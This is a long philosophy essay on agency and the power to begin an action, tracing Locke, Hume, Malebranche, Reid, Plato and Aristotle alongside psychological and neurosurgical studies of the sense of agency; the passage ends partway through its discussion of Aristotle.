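# Agency and the power to begin an action in minds, matter and machines

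## The difference between beginning an action and continuing a change

An agent, in the most general sense, is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The words can be applied loosely to almost anything, since rain acts on limestone and a magnet acts on iron filings. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly to mean doing things intentionally, and they widely agree that this involves the agent's starting the action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. They disagree about what starting an action consists of. The disagreement matters for free will and moral responsibility. It now matters in engineering too, where an "AI agent" is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next, though the name does not settle whether the program begins anything.

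In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (first published in 1689), the English philosopher John Locke uses a billiard ball to explain the difference between beginning a motion and continuing one. When a player's stick hits a ball at rest, the ball rolls. Locke calls this rolling "bare passion", using "passion" in its old sense of something that a thing undergoes rather than does. Even when the ball hits a second ball and sets it moving, Locke points out that the first ball loses as much motion as the second one gains. The first ball passes on motion it got from the stick, which got it from the player's arm.

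Locke thinks raising an arm is different. A person whose arm is at rest decides to raise it, and it rises "barely by willing it, barely by a thought of the mind". As far as the person can tell, nothing pushed it. Locke holds that we get our whole idea of the beginning of motion from noticing what happens in ourselves, because when we watch bodies, we see only motion passing from one to another.

Locke distinguishes active power, the power to make a change, from passive power, the power to receive one. Fire has an active power to melt gold, and gold has a passive power to melt. Near the end of the chapter he says that, strictly speaking, a thing has active power only when it "puts itself into action by its own power". A ball that moves other balls only because something moved it does not qualify, and perhaps fire does not either. Locke applies the same test to thinking. Someone looking at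 the moon is passive, because she cannot help receiving the idea of it while her eyes point that way. She is active when she chooses to look elsewhere or to call up a memory. He adds that grammar can obscure this difference, since "I see the moon" has an active verb but describes no action by the speaker.

A volition is an act of willing, such as the willing that precedes or accompanies the raising of an arm. Locke distinguishes it from preference and desire. A man may prefer flying to walking, but he never wills to fly, because he does not think he can. A man obliged to plead a case may will to speak while hoping not to persuade anyone.

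In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, Samuel Rickless shows that Locke often uses "action" for any motion of a body or operation of a mind, so even the jerk of a convulsive leg counts. "Beginning an action" needs a stronger sense of the word, in which the jerk happens to the leg's owner and is not an action.

### From the ball to the mind

The ball and the arm suggest an argument for a sharp line between minds and material things:

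1. A body moves only when something else moves it, and it moves other bodies only by handing on motion that it received.
2. Whatever only hands on motion does not begin any.
3. A mind, by willing, can move a limb that was at rest, and in doing so it produces motion that it did not receive.
4. So minds have a power to begin motion, and bodies lack it.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends almost entirely on its first and third steps. The first is a claim about physics. The third relies on the experience of acting, and philosophers have long disputed how much we can conclude from it.

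Locke himself never quite asserts the conclusion. His subject in the chapter is where our *idea* of power comes from, and he says outright that he is not inquiring into the origin of power itself. Whether matter is "wholly destitute of active power" is a question that he says "may be worth consideration", and then he leaves it. What he does claim is that bodies give us a "very obscure" idea of active power and that our own minds give us a clearer one. Even there he is relaxed: if a reader thinks that colliding bodies supply a perfectly clear idea of power, Locke says this will serve his purpose just as well, since he only wants to show that the idea comes from experience. (Isaac Watts, in *Remarks on Mr. Locke's Essay*, was inclined to think that children get the idea more from seeing bodies move bodies than from reflection.)

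Locke holds that watching bodies never shows us a beginning, but he does not infer that bodies never begin anything, and he had reasons not to. Brunello Lotti's *Natura e origine del movimento in Locke* (2020) recounts that Locke started from the hypothesis that bodies pass on motion only by impact, then revised that view in response to Newton's theory of gravitation. He also suggested elsewhere in the *Essay* that God could have given suitably arranged matter the power of thought. If that is possible, a thing could have a mind and be entirely material, so dividing things with a will from things without one would not be the same as dividing spirit from matter.

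### Four readings of "begin"

Much of the trouble with the argument comes from the word "begin", which can mean at least four things:

- *Start from rest*: a thing that was not changing starts to change.
- *Internal source*: the change is driven and triggered from within the thing, and no present outside push produces it.
- *Two-way power*: the thing can do something or refrain from it in the same circumstances.
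- *Undetermined origin*: nothing earlier had already settled that the change would occur.

We can compare a person getting up from a chair with a mousetrap that snaps when a mouse treads on the catch.

A billiard ball starts from rest when the stick hits it, but Locke saw that starting from rest is not enough to begin an action. When a blow sets a body in motion, he says, the change from rest to motion is little more an action of the body than the dent left by the same blow. If starting from rest were enough, bodies would begin actions constantly, and his argument would have no basis.

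An internal source is harder for a body to have. The ball has none, since the stick supplies its motion. The mousetrap has half of one. A spring that somebody loaded hours ago throws the bar across, but the mouse's foot releases the spring, so the trigger comes from outside and the trap fails. Other bodies pass easily. An alarm clock wound in the evening will ring at seven with nobody near it. Locke could reply that the clock is only passing on, slowly, the tension it got from the hand that wound it. But the person in the chair got her energy from lunch, and someone who counts the winding against the clock needs a reason not to count the lunch against her. And if she got up because the doorbell rang, she had an outside trigger, as the mousetrap did, yet most people would still call getting up her own doing.

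This reading seems to sort things by degree, and it does not obviously put all minds on one side. Locke does not think an inner source is enough to make anyone free. He writes that to be driven by "a blind impulse from without, or from within, is little odds".

The person seems to have a two-way power that the trap seems to lack. A working mousetrap has to snap when its spring is loaded and a foot is on the catch, whereas the person who hears the bell can get up or stay where she is. Locke defines liberty in these terms. As Rickless states the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is free with respect to an action if she has the power to do it when she wills to do it, and the power not to do it when she wills not to.

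For Locke, liberty is a two-way power to do something if one wills to and to refrain if one wills to. He imagines that people carry a sleeping man into a room with a friend he has been longing to see, and lock him in. The man wakes, is delighted, and stays. He stays voluntarily, because he wills to, but he is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he willed to. Someone strapped into a chair without knowing it may likewise sit there voluntarily but have no two-way power over sitting. A tennis ball lacks liberty because it has no volitions for its movements to follow.

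The phrase "in the same circumstances" can mean two things. It may mean the same room, the same doorbell and the same working legs. In that case the person plainly has the power, and whether she gets up or stays depends on her will. Or it may mean that everything is the same, including her thirst, her thoughts and the state of her nerves. The claim that she could still have done either is then much stronger, and it leads to the idea of an undetermined origin.

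Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. If it is true, then it was settled before she was born that she would get up at four minutes past three. She still starts from rest, and she can still get up or stay as she wills, but her getting up has no undetermined origin. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant gave a classic statement of the demand for such an origin, the thesis that there must be a "causality of freedom" besides causality according to the laws of nature. He set this thesis against its opposite and gave a proof of each. Even if the demand were met, an undetermined origin would not be enough for action. If a mousetrap had a faulty catch that slipped at random, with nothing earlier settling when, its snap would have an undetermined origin, but we would not say that the trap had *done* something in the sense in which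 the person did.

### What moves the will

Suppose the person got up because she was thirsty. Did she begin the movement, or did the thirst?

Locke asks what determines the will and gives two answers. The first is "the mind", meaning the agent itself, using its power in a particular way. The second is for someone who wants to know what moves the mind to use its power this way on this occasion. Locke answers that satisfaction with our present state keeps us in it, and some "uneasiness" moves us to change it.

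Later philosophers separated these answers more sharply. In event causation, one event causes another, as when forming an intention causes a person's legs to straighten. In agent causation, the cause is the agent herself, and not any event or state in her. Locke's first answer sounds like agent causation and his second like event causation, and he shows no sign of thinking he must choose between them. Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of the following century, chose agent causation.

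Locke uses "uneasiness" to mean any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind, including desire, which he treats as unease at the lack of something. He had earlier held, in the first edition, that the will follows whatever looks like the greater good. His friend William Molyneux complained that this made every sin an error of the understanding, and that it seemed harsh to damn a man for understanding no better than he does. Locke rewrote the chapter for the second edition of 1694.

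Locke supports the new view with everyday examples. A poor man who is persuaded that plenty is better than poverty will still not act as long as he is content. A drunkard can see that he is losing his health and money, admit that both are worth more than wine and idle company, and still go to the tavern when the usual hour comes and he starts to miss them. Locke adds that if the greater good in view moved the will, anyone who thought heaven even possible would pursue nothing else, and few people live like that. He also argues that a future good is absent and so cannot act on the mind now, whereas the uneasiness of wanting it is already present. When we feel several uneasinesses at once, the strongest of those we think we can remove ordinarily moves the will.

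This begins to resemble the billiard table example. Rickless collects the verbs that Locke uses for uneasiness (it drives, pushes, spurs and lays hold of the will) and concludes that Lockean volitions have causes, though perhaps not causes that determine them by law. The thirsty person still differs from the ball, because the stick passes its motion to the ball, while thirst contains no motion of the legs and instead prompts a volition that moves them. But this cannot be the whole difference, because the mouse's foot does not supply the motion of the bar either.

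Locke says that in most cases the mind can suspend a desire, holding off from acting while it looks at the thing it wants from several sides and weighs it against other things. The thirsty person can finish her page before she gets a drink, or stay in the chair because she remembers that the doctor told her to drink nothing before the operation. An ordinary mousetrap cannot do this. Locke calls this power the source of all liberty, and it seems to mark a real difference between being prompted to act and being pushed, although a sceptic could describe it as a difference in how complicated the mechanism is.

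Locke thinks it absurd to ask whether she was also free to *will* to get up. If her volition to stand were free only when an earlier volition had chosen it, that earlier volition would be free only when a still earlier one had chosen it, and so on without end. Most commentators read him as concluding that nobody is free to will. Rickless belongs to a minority who think his answer is a trivial yes, because asking whether a man can will what he wills is like asking whether he can steal what he steals. On both readings, Locke puts no second act of will behind the first. For him, a mind begins a movement when its volition produces the movement, even if something prompted the volition.

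It follows that a Lockean mind can begin an action even if the action is determined. Rickless thinks that Locke would have found determinism no threat to freedom of action if someone had put it to him directly, and the chapter contains a case that fits. A prisoner whose chains are knocked off and whose door is opened is at liberty to go or stay, even if the darkness of the night and the lack of other lodging "absolutely" determine him to stay. This interpretation is least secure on the power of suspension. If the strongest uneasiness does not always determine the will, something must explain why the mind pauses when it does. Vere Chappell, a Locke scholar, took some late revisions to the chapter to mean that an undetermined volition explains the pause. But Locke says in many places that only uneasiness ever sets us on a new action, and a decision to wait would presumably need some uneasiness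 too.

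## What the experience of acting can show

Locke's evidence that a mind can produce motion it did not receive is introspective. Anyone can repeat the observation, and raising an arm feels different from having somebody else lift it. But a person who raises her arm observes little more than her willing, the movement that follows, and the absence of a push from outside. Later philosophers asked whether she also observes a *power*, meaning something in the willing that makes the arm go up.

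### Hume's three arguments

In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, the seventh section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argues that we do not experience our own power to act. He held that every simple idea copies an impression, which is something we have sensed or felt, so anyone who claims to have an idea of power should be able to point to the impression it came from. Watching one billiard ball hit another does not supply that impression, he thinks, because we see only one motion and then another. He thinks the will does not supply it either. He accepts that our limbs move when we will them to and that we are conscious of this all the time, but he denies that we are conscious of whatever connects the willing with the movement.

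He argues first from our ignorance of how a mind connects with a body. Moving mountains by a secret wish, he says, would be no more extraordinary than moving a finger by a thought. If consciousness showed us a power in the will, we would understand how the will produces the movement, but we do not understand this at all.

This argument seems to require too much. A person can taste the salt in her soup without knowing what salt is made of, so perhaps she can feel her power over her arm without knowing how it works. Hume would answer that knowing a power means knowing the feature of the cause that enables it to produce the effect. Someone who perceived that feature could predict the effect before ever seeing it, and nobody could do this with the will. But a reader with a less demanding idea of power can resist the argument.

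Hume's second argument is about the limits of the will. We can move our tongue and fingers at will but not our heart or liver, and we know where the boundary lies only from experience. If we felt a power over our fingers, he argues, we would also know why our control stops where it does. He adds the case of a man whose arm is suddenly paralysed. At first the man often tries to move it, and he is as conscious of a power to command the arm as a healthy man is, though he has no such power. Since Hume holds that consciousness never deceives us, he concludes that neither man is conscious of a power.

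The paralysed man is a stronger case than the liver. Even if we think that consciousness can deceive us, his case shows that willing can feel the same with or without the power to move. Joshua Wood's *Locke, Active Power, and a Puzzle about Ascription* (2023) cites a 1701 letter in which Locke says that a paralytic's act of willing is as complete as it was when he could move his hand. A defender of introspection might say that the paralysed man is conscious only of trying. That seems right, but then the healthy man may also be conscious only of trying, and he learns from his arm's movement that he has the power.

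Hume's third argument comes from anatomy. The will moves the arm only indirectly, by first acting on muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", a fluid that physiologists of the time believed ran through the nerves. The person knows nothing about any of these. She wills one event, but a different one happens inside her, and a long series of others follows before her arm goes up. Hume asks how she could be conscious of a power to move her arm when her only power is to move the spirits. We would now talk about electrical impulses instead, but the argument is the same.

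It does not follow that she lacks the power to raise her arm. Someone who flips a switch has the power to light a room even if she knows nothing about wiring. But the anatomy does undermine the claim that she feels how her willing works.

Hume gives parallel arguments about thinking, where Locke had also found active power. We do not know how a mind produces an idea, and our control over our ideas has limits that we learn only by experience. This control also varies for reasons we cannot find by introspection. Hume observes that we have more command of our thoughts in the morning than in the evening, and more when fasting than after a full meal.

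In a note, Hume considers the feeling of effort, such as when we push against something heavy. This is probably the best candidate for an impression of power. He objects that we attribute power to many things that make no effort, including God and inanimate matter, and that we know what will follow an effort only because we have seen it follow before. But he admits that the feeling "enters very much" into the ordinary, inexact idea of power. This is a significant concession to Locke, who wanted to know where that ordinary idea comes from.

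Hume himself argues that when we have often seen one kind of event follow another, we come to expect the second as soon as the first appears, and that our idea of power is a copy of this felt habit of expectation. If he is right, the arm and the billiard ball are alike, since in both cases we have learned from repetition what follows what.

### Willing as the occasion for God's act

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and philosopher, made several of Hume's points before him but drew a much stranger conclusion from them. In *The Search for Truth* (1674–75), he defends occasionalism, the view that God is the only true cause and that everything else merely provides occasions for God to act. On this view, when a person wills her arm to rise, God raises it according to a general law he has laid down.

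Malebranche defines a true cause as one that the mind perceives to have a necessary connection with its effect. He argues that we perceive no such connection between our willing and the movement of our arms, since we can conceive of one without the other. We do perceive one between God's will and what God wills, because it would be a contradiction for an infinitely perfect being to will something and for it not to happen.

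Malebranche also argues that people don't know how they move their bodies. Even a man who cannot turn a tower upside down knows what he would have to do, but no one knows what he must do to move a finger by means of animal spirits. People who have never heard of nerves often move their arms more skilfully than anatomists do. Malebranche concludes that people will their movements, but only God knows how to bring them about.

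This second argument assumes that nobody can do a thing without knowing how it is done. Stoneham (2018), in *Action, Knowledge and Embodiment in Berkeley and Locke*, distinguishes two readings of the Irish philosopher George Berkeley's denial that agency can be "blind". It could mean only that an agent must represent what it is doing, or that the agent must also have some further knowledge of it. A person raising her arm has the rising of her arm in mind, so she meets the weaker condition. Malebranche needs a strong condition about knowledge, and it is hard to see why we should accept it, since children learn to ride bicycles without being able to explain how they stay upright.

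Locke and Hume both rejected occasionalism. Locke complained, as Wood recounts, that it limits God's power while claiming to extend it. He thought it a greater achievement to make a watch that strikes the hour by its own works than one that needs its maker to ring the bell each time. Hume said that the theory takes us into "fairy land", far beyond what our experience equips us to judge. He also argued that we understand how a divine mind moves bodies no better than we understand how our own does, so if our ignorance were a reason to deny power to human wills, it would be a reason to deny it to God as well.

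Few philosophers now hold Malebranche's view, occasionalism, but it is still a useful test of Locke's evidence. If God did raise our arms whenever we willed them to rise, raising an arm would feel exactly as it does now. So people who reject occasionalism must have grounds other than that feeling.

### Reid's reply to Hume

Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind* (1788), defends our idea of power against Hume. He replies mostly to the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where Hume denied that we have any such idea, and does not take up the three arguments of the *Enquiry* one by one. He first challenges Hume's rule that every simple idea copies an impression. Reid says that Hume bases this rule on examples, and that nobody has examined every idea a human mind can have. A rule based on examples fails if there is an exception, so Hume cannot use it to dismiss the idea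 of power without first examining that idea.

Reid also points out that people have opinions about power, such as the belief that nothing changes without a cause that has the power to change it. Even if this opinion were false, they could not hold it without an idea of power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* collects his other evidence. Small children understand the difference between hitting and being hit. People deliberate, make promises and give orders, which would make no sense unless they thought some things were in their power. Reid agrees with Locke that we get our first ideas of power from the changes we ourselves produce. He thinks we are conscious of exerting power, though not of the power itself.

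This is a good answer to someone who says that we have no idea of power, but less of an answer to the *Enquiry*, where Hume finds a source for the idea in habit. It also doesn't show that our exertions produce our movements, as Reid knew. Alvarez (2010), in *Thomas Reid*, quotes his admission that we perceive no necessary connection between a volition and the motion that follows it. Whether the volition acts on the nerves and muscles, or is only an occasion for something else to act on them, "is hid from us". Reid allows that Malebranche may be right about our limbs, and he sees no good reason not to extend the same doubt to our control over our thoughts.

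Reid did not think this mattered much. He held that if a man knows an event depends on his will and deliberately wills it, he is morally responsible for it, whatever else helped to bring it about. Alvarez thinks it is self-defeating to explain human agency as a power to change bodies and then allow that there may be no such power. She also says that we are more certain that we can affect the physical world than of any theory of action. This seems right, but the certainty seems to come from a lifetime of arms going up when people meant them to, which is the kind of evidence Hume said we have. I doubt that it comes from looking inward at the moment of willing.

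### How well the feeling tracks the doing

The feeling of acting might still be a reliable sign that we are acting. A driver cannot see the petrol in her tank, but she can usually trust the gauge. Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the feeling of controlling our actions and, through them, events outside us. They test this feeling by trying to separate it from actual control.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, looked for signs of agency in how people perceive time. Nine people watched a clock hand that circled once every 2.56 seconds. In one condition, they pressed a key whenever they chose, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. In another, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, made their own hand twitch before the tone. In a third, the experimenters applied the pulse elsewhere on the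 head, so it clicked but caused no movement. The subjects reported where the clock hand had been either when they pressed, twitched or heard the click, or when the tone sounded. The experimenters compared these reports with reports of the same events happening alone.

| What came before the tone | Shift in its perceived time | Shift in the tone's perceived time |
|---|---|---|
| A key press the subject chose to make | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
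| A twitch caused by the magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| A click with no movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

The gap between action and tone seemed about 61 milliseconds shorter when people acted voluntarily and about 58 milliseconds longer when the magnet moved their hands. Haggard and colleagues called the shortening "intentional binding" and proposed that the brain has a specific mechanism that ties intentional actions to their effects. In a second experiment, with twelve people, they varied the delay between action and tone. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block of trials, people heard the tone 97 milliseconds early after a 250-millisecond delay, but only 11 milliseconds early after a 650-millisecond delay. When the delays varied unpredictably, the shift at 250 milliseconds fell to 32 milliseconds.

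Researchers then used binding to measure the sense of agency without asking people whether they felt in control. But the effect is strongest when the tone comes soon after the action and at a predictable time, and people also readily take one event to have caused another under these conditions. Perhaps binding comes from perceiving a cause and has nothing special to do with intention.

Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and their colleagues tested this in a study described in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). Volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets while a motion tracker followed their hands. The experimenters compared trials in which the volunteers acted with trials in which they only watched a virtual action, matching the timing and position of what the volunteers saw and heard. The binding was the same size in both. Suzuki and his colleagues concluded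 that binding need not reflect intention or agency.

The question is still open. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, raised doubts about the study's results and then ran a replication. Findings on involuntary movement are also mixed. In *Awareness of somatic events associated with a voluntary action*, the experimenters used a bodily twitch as the effect instead of a tone, and binding again reversed when the movement before it was passive. But when other experimenters moved people's fingers with a mechanical lever, they still found some binding, though less than for voluntary presses. The strangeness of a sudden twitch from a magnet may explain part of what Haggard and his colleagues found.

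Other psychologists asked people directly whether they had intended something. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley had each participant share control of a computer mouse with a secret accomplice of the experimenters. Together they moved a pointer around a screen of small objects and stopped it every so often. On some trials the accomplice forced the pointer to stop at a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" through headphones shortly before the stop, well before it, or just after it. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop when they had heard the word one to five seconds beforehand.

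Wegner and Wheatley concluded that we do not directly perceive our will at work, but feel that we willed an action when a thought of the action comes just before it, matches it and seems to be its only cause. Nahmias (2005) traces this theory to Hume's account of how we perceive causes in general. Wegner later made the stronger claim that the experience of will indicates that we *think* we caused an action, and does not reveal how the action came about.

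Critics doubt that the shared-mouse experiment supports so strong a conclusion. The participants' hands were on the mouse and moving it, so they may have felt, correctly, that they were contributing to a joint action, but misjudged how much. That mistake would not show that the ordinary experience of raising one's own arm is an illusion. Using this kind of research to support Hume is also somewhat circular, because the research can start from his claim that we only infer our own causation and never observe it. Aarts (2005), for example, cites Hume for that claim.

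Brain surgeons have separated the feeling of acting from the movement more directly. When the Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the motor cortex of awake patients with an electrode, a patient's hand would move. Patients told him that he had moved the hand and they had not, so their sense of agency was accurate. Penfield also reported finding no place in the cortex where stimulation would make a patient decide something.

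Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients reported wanting to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, some believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved but were unaware of it and denied it.

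The patients who believed they had moved resemble Hume's paralysed man, except that they had the feeling of success as well as of trying. Penfield could reply that an urge to move is not a decision to move, but if an electrode can produce an urge, finding one in oneself does not prove that it began there. We should be careful about generalising from seven people with brain tumours, though. Tampering with one fuel gauge so that it reads full when the tank is empty gives other drivers little reason to distrust theirs. These experiments show that the sense of agency can go wrong, but not that it usually does, and Penfield's patients are some evidence that it is often accurate.

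### What the feeling could not tell us even if it were reliable

Wood argues that even if the sense of agency were never wrong, and a person's willing caused her arm to move whenever she felt that it did, Locke still could not conclude that she exercised *active* power.

On Wood's reading, Locke thinks we call one thing the cause of another because we find the second regularly follows the first. We say heat melts wax because wax constantly melts when we heat it, and we call the will a cause on the same basis. Wood quotes Robert Bragge, who wrote in 1725 that if we did not see it every day, moving a hand by mere volition would be "as strange a Thing as an Apparition".

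A cause need not be active in Locke's sense. In Wood's example, the wind carries a leaf onto a pond. The leaf disturbs the water, so it is a cause, but it only passes on the motion the wind gave it. To know that a person's will is active, we would have to know that it is not like the leaf, and Locke offers no test for this. Wood calls this the ascription puzzle. Without a test, Locke can show neither that minds have active power nor that bodies lack it.

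Locke seems to have seen the problem. In a 1685 draft of the *Essay*, he wrote that all creatures can undergo change "but have not in themselves an active power to produce it", then crossed the passage out. Wood thinks Locke was uncomfortable stating this consequence so starkly, and that nothing in the published book rules it out.

Some Locke scholars think he has an answer. Antonia LoLordo suggests that, for Locke, we can literally observe ourselves producing a change when we act. Vere Chappell says that if we see a thing do something, we can infer at once that it has the power to do it. Wood replies to Chappell that to see a change as something a person *does* rather than undergoes, we must already have a way of telling doing from undergoing, and Locke has not given us one. I think a similar reply works against LoLordo. Even if we could observe the will producing a movement, we would still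 need to know whether something else had produced the willing.

When the thirsty person gets up from her chair, she may feel her willing straighten her legs. But her thirst may have moved her will as the wind moves the leaf, and she would feel the same either way.

How much she can learn from her experience depends on what we mean by "begin". She can tell that her legs were at rest and then moved. She has some evidence that the movement had an internal source, since she noticed no outside push and people can often tell when something else is moving them, though she could have missed a push. She may feel that she could have stayed in her chair, but she observes only what she did, so she cannot check whether she could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. She cannot feel that her action had an undetermined origin, because she would have to perceive that no earlier cause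 had settled it, including causes in her brain that she is unaware of.

None of this refutes Locke's claim about where we get the *idea* of beginning a motion. A child can get the idea of magic from watching a conjuror who has no magical powers. In the same way, we could get the idea of beginning a motion from raising our arms even if nobody has ever begun one, and Wood thinks we should read Locke this way. This account of the idea is plausible, and Hume's remark about effort gives it some support. But the argument for a line between minds and bodies works only if minds have the power itself, and the experience of acting cannot establish that they do.

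## Arguments that a chain of motion needs a self-mover

Reasoning may show that something must have the power to begin a motion, even if looking inward cannot show that a mind has it. If everything that moves gets its motion from something else, as Locke's billiard ball does, it is hard to see how any motion began. Since antiquity, philosophers have argued from this that something must move itself, and some have said that it is the soul.

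### Plato's self-moving soul

A classic version of the argument is in Book X of Plato's *Laws* (in R. G. Bury's translation of 1926), where an unnamed Athenian tries to prove to disbelievers that gods exist. He lists ten kinds of motion, but he cares about only two: motion that moves other things and cannot move itself, and motion that moves both itself and other things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

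1. When one thing changes another, and that one changes a third, nothing that moves only because something else moved it can be the first source of the change.
2. So the first source must be something that moves itself.
3. If everything in the world stood still, only a self-moving motion could arise first, because nothing else would be moving that could set it off.
4. When we see a thing made of earth, water or fire move itself, we say that it is alive, and we say the same of things that have souls.
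5. The definition of soul is "the motion able to move itself".
6. So soul is the source of all motion, is older than body, and governs it.

Plato had argued similarly in the *Phaedrus*, an earlier dialogue. He says there that the bodies with souls are those whose movement comes from within, not from outside. He also argues that a source of motion cannot perish, because heaven and earth would then collapse and stand still, with nothing to set them moving again. *The Relationship of the Unmoved Mover and the Self-Mover*, a study of how later Platonists read these texts, sets out the proof of immortality that Plato builds on this: the soul moves itself, whatever moves itself is always in motion, and whatever is always in motion is immortal.

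It follows that the soul in the *Phaedrus* starts the movements of bodies but has itself always been in motion.

### Does the chain need a first member?

The first step in the *Laws* shows only that if the series has a first member, nothing else moved that member. This is hard to dispute, since it follows from what "first" means, but Plato does not argue here that there is a first member. Someone who thinks the world has always existed can say that every moving thing got its motion from an earlier one and that the series has no first member, just as there is no smallest negative number.

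Aristotle, in *Physics*, Book VIII, does argue for a first member. He says that an infinite series of movers is impossible, "since in an infinite series there is no first term". This only restates what his opponent believes. He has a better argument about instruments. A man moves a stone with a stick. The stick moves the stone only because the hand moves the stick, and the hand moves only because the man moves it. A stick does not push stones by its own agency, and it would not help to put a second stick behind the first, or a thousand. Aristotle concludes that the series must reach something that does move things by its own agency, and in this example he stops at the man. (Roderick Chisholm, a twentieth-century American philosopher, would call every human agent a prime mover.)

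The stick, the hand and the man all act at the same time. This matters because Aristotle did not object to a series that goes back for ever in time, and thought there had always been motion. The billiard balls move one after another, and the first may have stopped before the second hits the third, so the argument about the stick does not obviously apply to them. The argument also assumes that everything in the series is like a stick, with no power of its own to move anything, but the dispute is about whether matter in general is like that.

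An endless series explains each movement by an earlier one, but we might still feel that it doesn't explain why there is motion rather than universal stillness. This is a reasonable complaint, but a self-mover leaves us with much the same question, since we can ask why it exists and why it moves.

Plato's next step, from a first source of motion to a self-moving one, also has a gap, because the first source might move other things without moving at all. *The Relationship of the Unmoved Mover and the Self-Mover* suggests that Plato ruled this out because he thought a cause must have the property it produces. On this view, fire can make a pot hot only if the fire is hot, and only a moving thing can make something else move. But the principle isn't true in general, since the cause of a death need not be dead, and a loaf lying still on a shelf can make a hungry person walk across a room.

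The argument from universal stillness is no stronger. If everything once stood still, the first movement did not come from an earlier push. But a mousetrap's faulty catch could also slip at random, without an earlier push, and that would hardly show that the trap was alive.

The argument then has to get from self-motion to soul. The Athenian's companion Clinias readily agrees that whatever moves itself is alive, and the Athenian then defines soul as whatever moves itself. Under that definition, the argument shows at most that something that moves itself exists. Yet the Athenian concludes that wishes, calculations, memories and true opinions are older than the length and depth of bodies. He is now using "soul" for something like a mind, and the regress does not show that the source of the first motion could remember or wish for anything.

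### Aristotle divides the self-mover

Aristotle agrees that a series of movers must end, but he denies that anything can move itself *as a whole*. He thinks whatever causes a change must already have what the changing thing is acquiring. A thing that heated itself as a whole would have to be already hot to do the heating and not yet hot to undergo it. Similarly, someone who taught himself a geometry lesson would have to both know it and not know it.

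A self-mover must have a part that does the moving and another part that it moves. In Aristotle's example, A moves B, B moves C, and nothing moves A. The whole ABC moves itself. If we remove C, what remains still moves itself, but if we remove A, the rest does not. The movement therefore begins with A, which causes motion without undergoing it. In an animal, A is the soul and B is the body.

Aristotle also has to account for lifeless things that seem to move by themselves, such as rising flames and falling stones. In Book II he had said that natural things, unlike beds and coats, have a source of motion within them. Laraway's *Aristotle's Accounts of Motion in Physics II and VIII* contrasts this passage with what Book VIII says about animals. But in Book VIII Aristotle denies that fire moves itself upwards. He says that a thing that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk, and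 fire cannot stop itself from rising. The power to move or not to move is close to what Locke would later call liberty.

Aristotle holds that a stone contains a source of being moved but not of causing motion. It falls because of whatever made it heavy and whatever removed the obstacle, as when somebody pulls away the pillar that holds up a roof. He would presumably say the same of the mousetrap.

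Animals are a harder case for Aristotle. A sleeping dog gets up and walks off, and nothing seems to have pushed it. Coren (2019), in *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, explains why this worried him. If a duck can start moving from complete stillness with no outside cause, perhaps the universe once did too, in which case there was a time without motion.

Aristotle answers that the animal was never completely still. Some part of it is always moving, and its surroundings may cause that motion. The animal breathes air and eats food, sleeps while the food is digested, and wakes and moves when the nourishment spreads through its body. Changes like these may set off thought or appetite, which then moves the whole animal. Aristotle concludes that animals move themselves only from place to place, and that even this motion "is not strictly originated by them". He thus anticipated the objection that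 a person who gets up from her chair owes her energy to the food she ate.

### How seeing leads to walking

Aristotle still has to explain how a soul that does not move can move a body. He does this in a short treatise, *De Motu Animalium* ("On the Motion of Animals"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) reconstructs his answer, which we can apply to a thirsty animal that comes upon a pool:

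1. The animal perceives the water as something good for it. Perceiving is an activity of the soul, but Aristotle does not count it as a motion of the soul, so the soul can start the process without moving.
2. The body reacts to the perception by heating up, as it would cool down at the sight of something painful. Desire consists partly in this heating or cooling.
3. The change of temperature makes a gas near the heart expand or contract, which turns heat into mechanical force.
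4. This force acts on the tendons and joints, and the animal walks to the water.

Aristotle compares the later stages to the workings of automatic puppets. He thinks every such movement also needs something at rest to push against. An elbow can be a fixed point for the forearm, for example, and the ground is one for the whole animal, which is why mice stuck in pitch cannot move forward.

For human beings, thought can take the place of perception. Aristotle compares this to drawing a conclusion from two premises, except that the conclusion is an action. For example, someone thinks that every human being should walk and that he is a human being, and he walks at once. Staying in place can also count as self-motion in this theory.

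Calling the soul an "unmoved mover" need not mean that it acts free of earlier causes. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, Aristotle gives something like a law: when an animal desires something and perceives it within reach, the perception activates the desire, and if the desire is strong enough, the animal moves. The soul is then an internal source of the movement, but nothing in this account makes the movement's origin undetermined. The same would be true if we replaced Aristotle's heat and gas with nerves and muscles. Locke's account of the uneasiness that moves the will has a similar structure.

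### Does Aristotle give up self-motion?

Scholars disagree about whether any real self-motion is left. Sarah Waterlow, who later wrote as Sarah Broadie, thought the idea "simply cannot bear the explanatory burden" that Aristotle places on it in Book VIII of the *Physics*. Coren reports that Robert Wardy is similarly doubtful about an argument in Book VII. Aristotle says there that everything in motion has parts, and that it comes to rest if one of them does. He adds that if a thing comes to rest because something else has, something else was moving it. This might seem to rule out self-movers.

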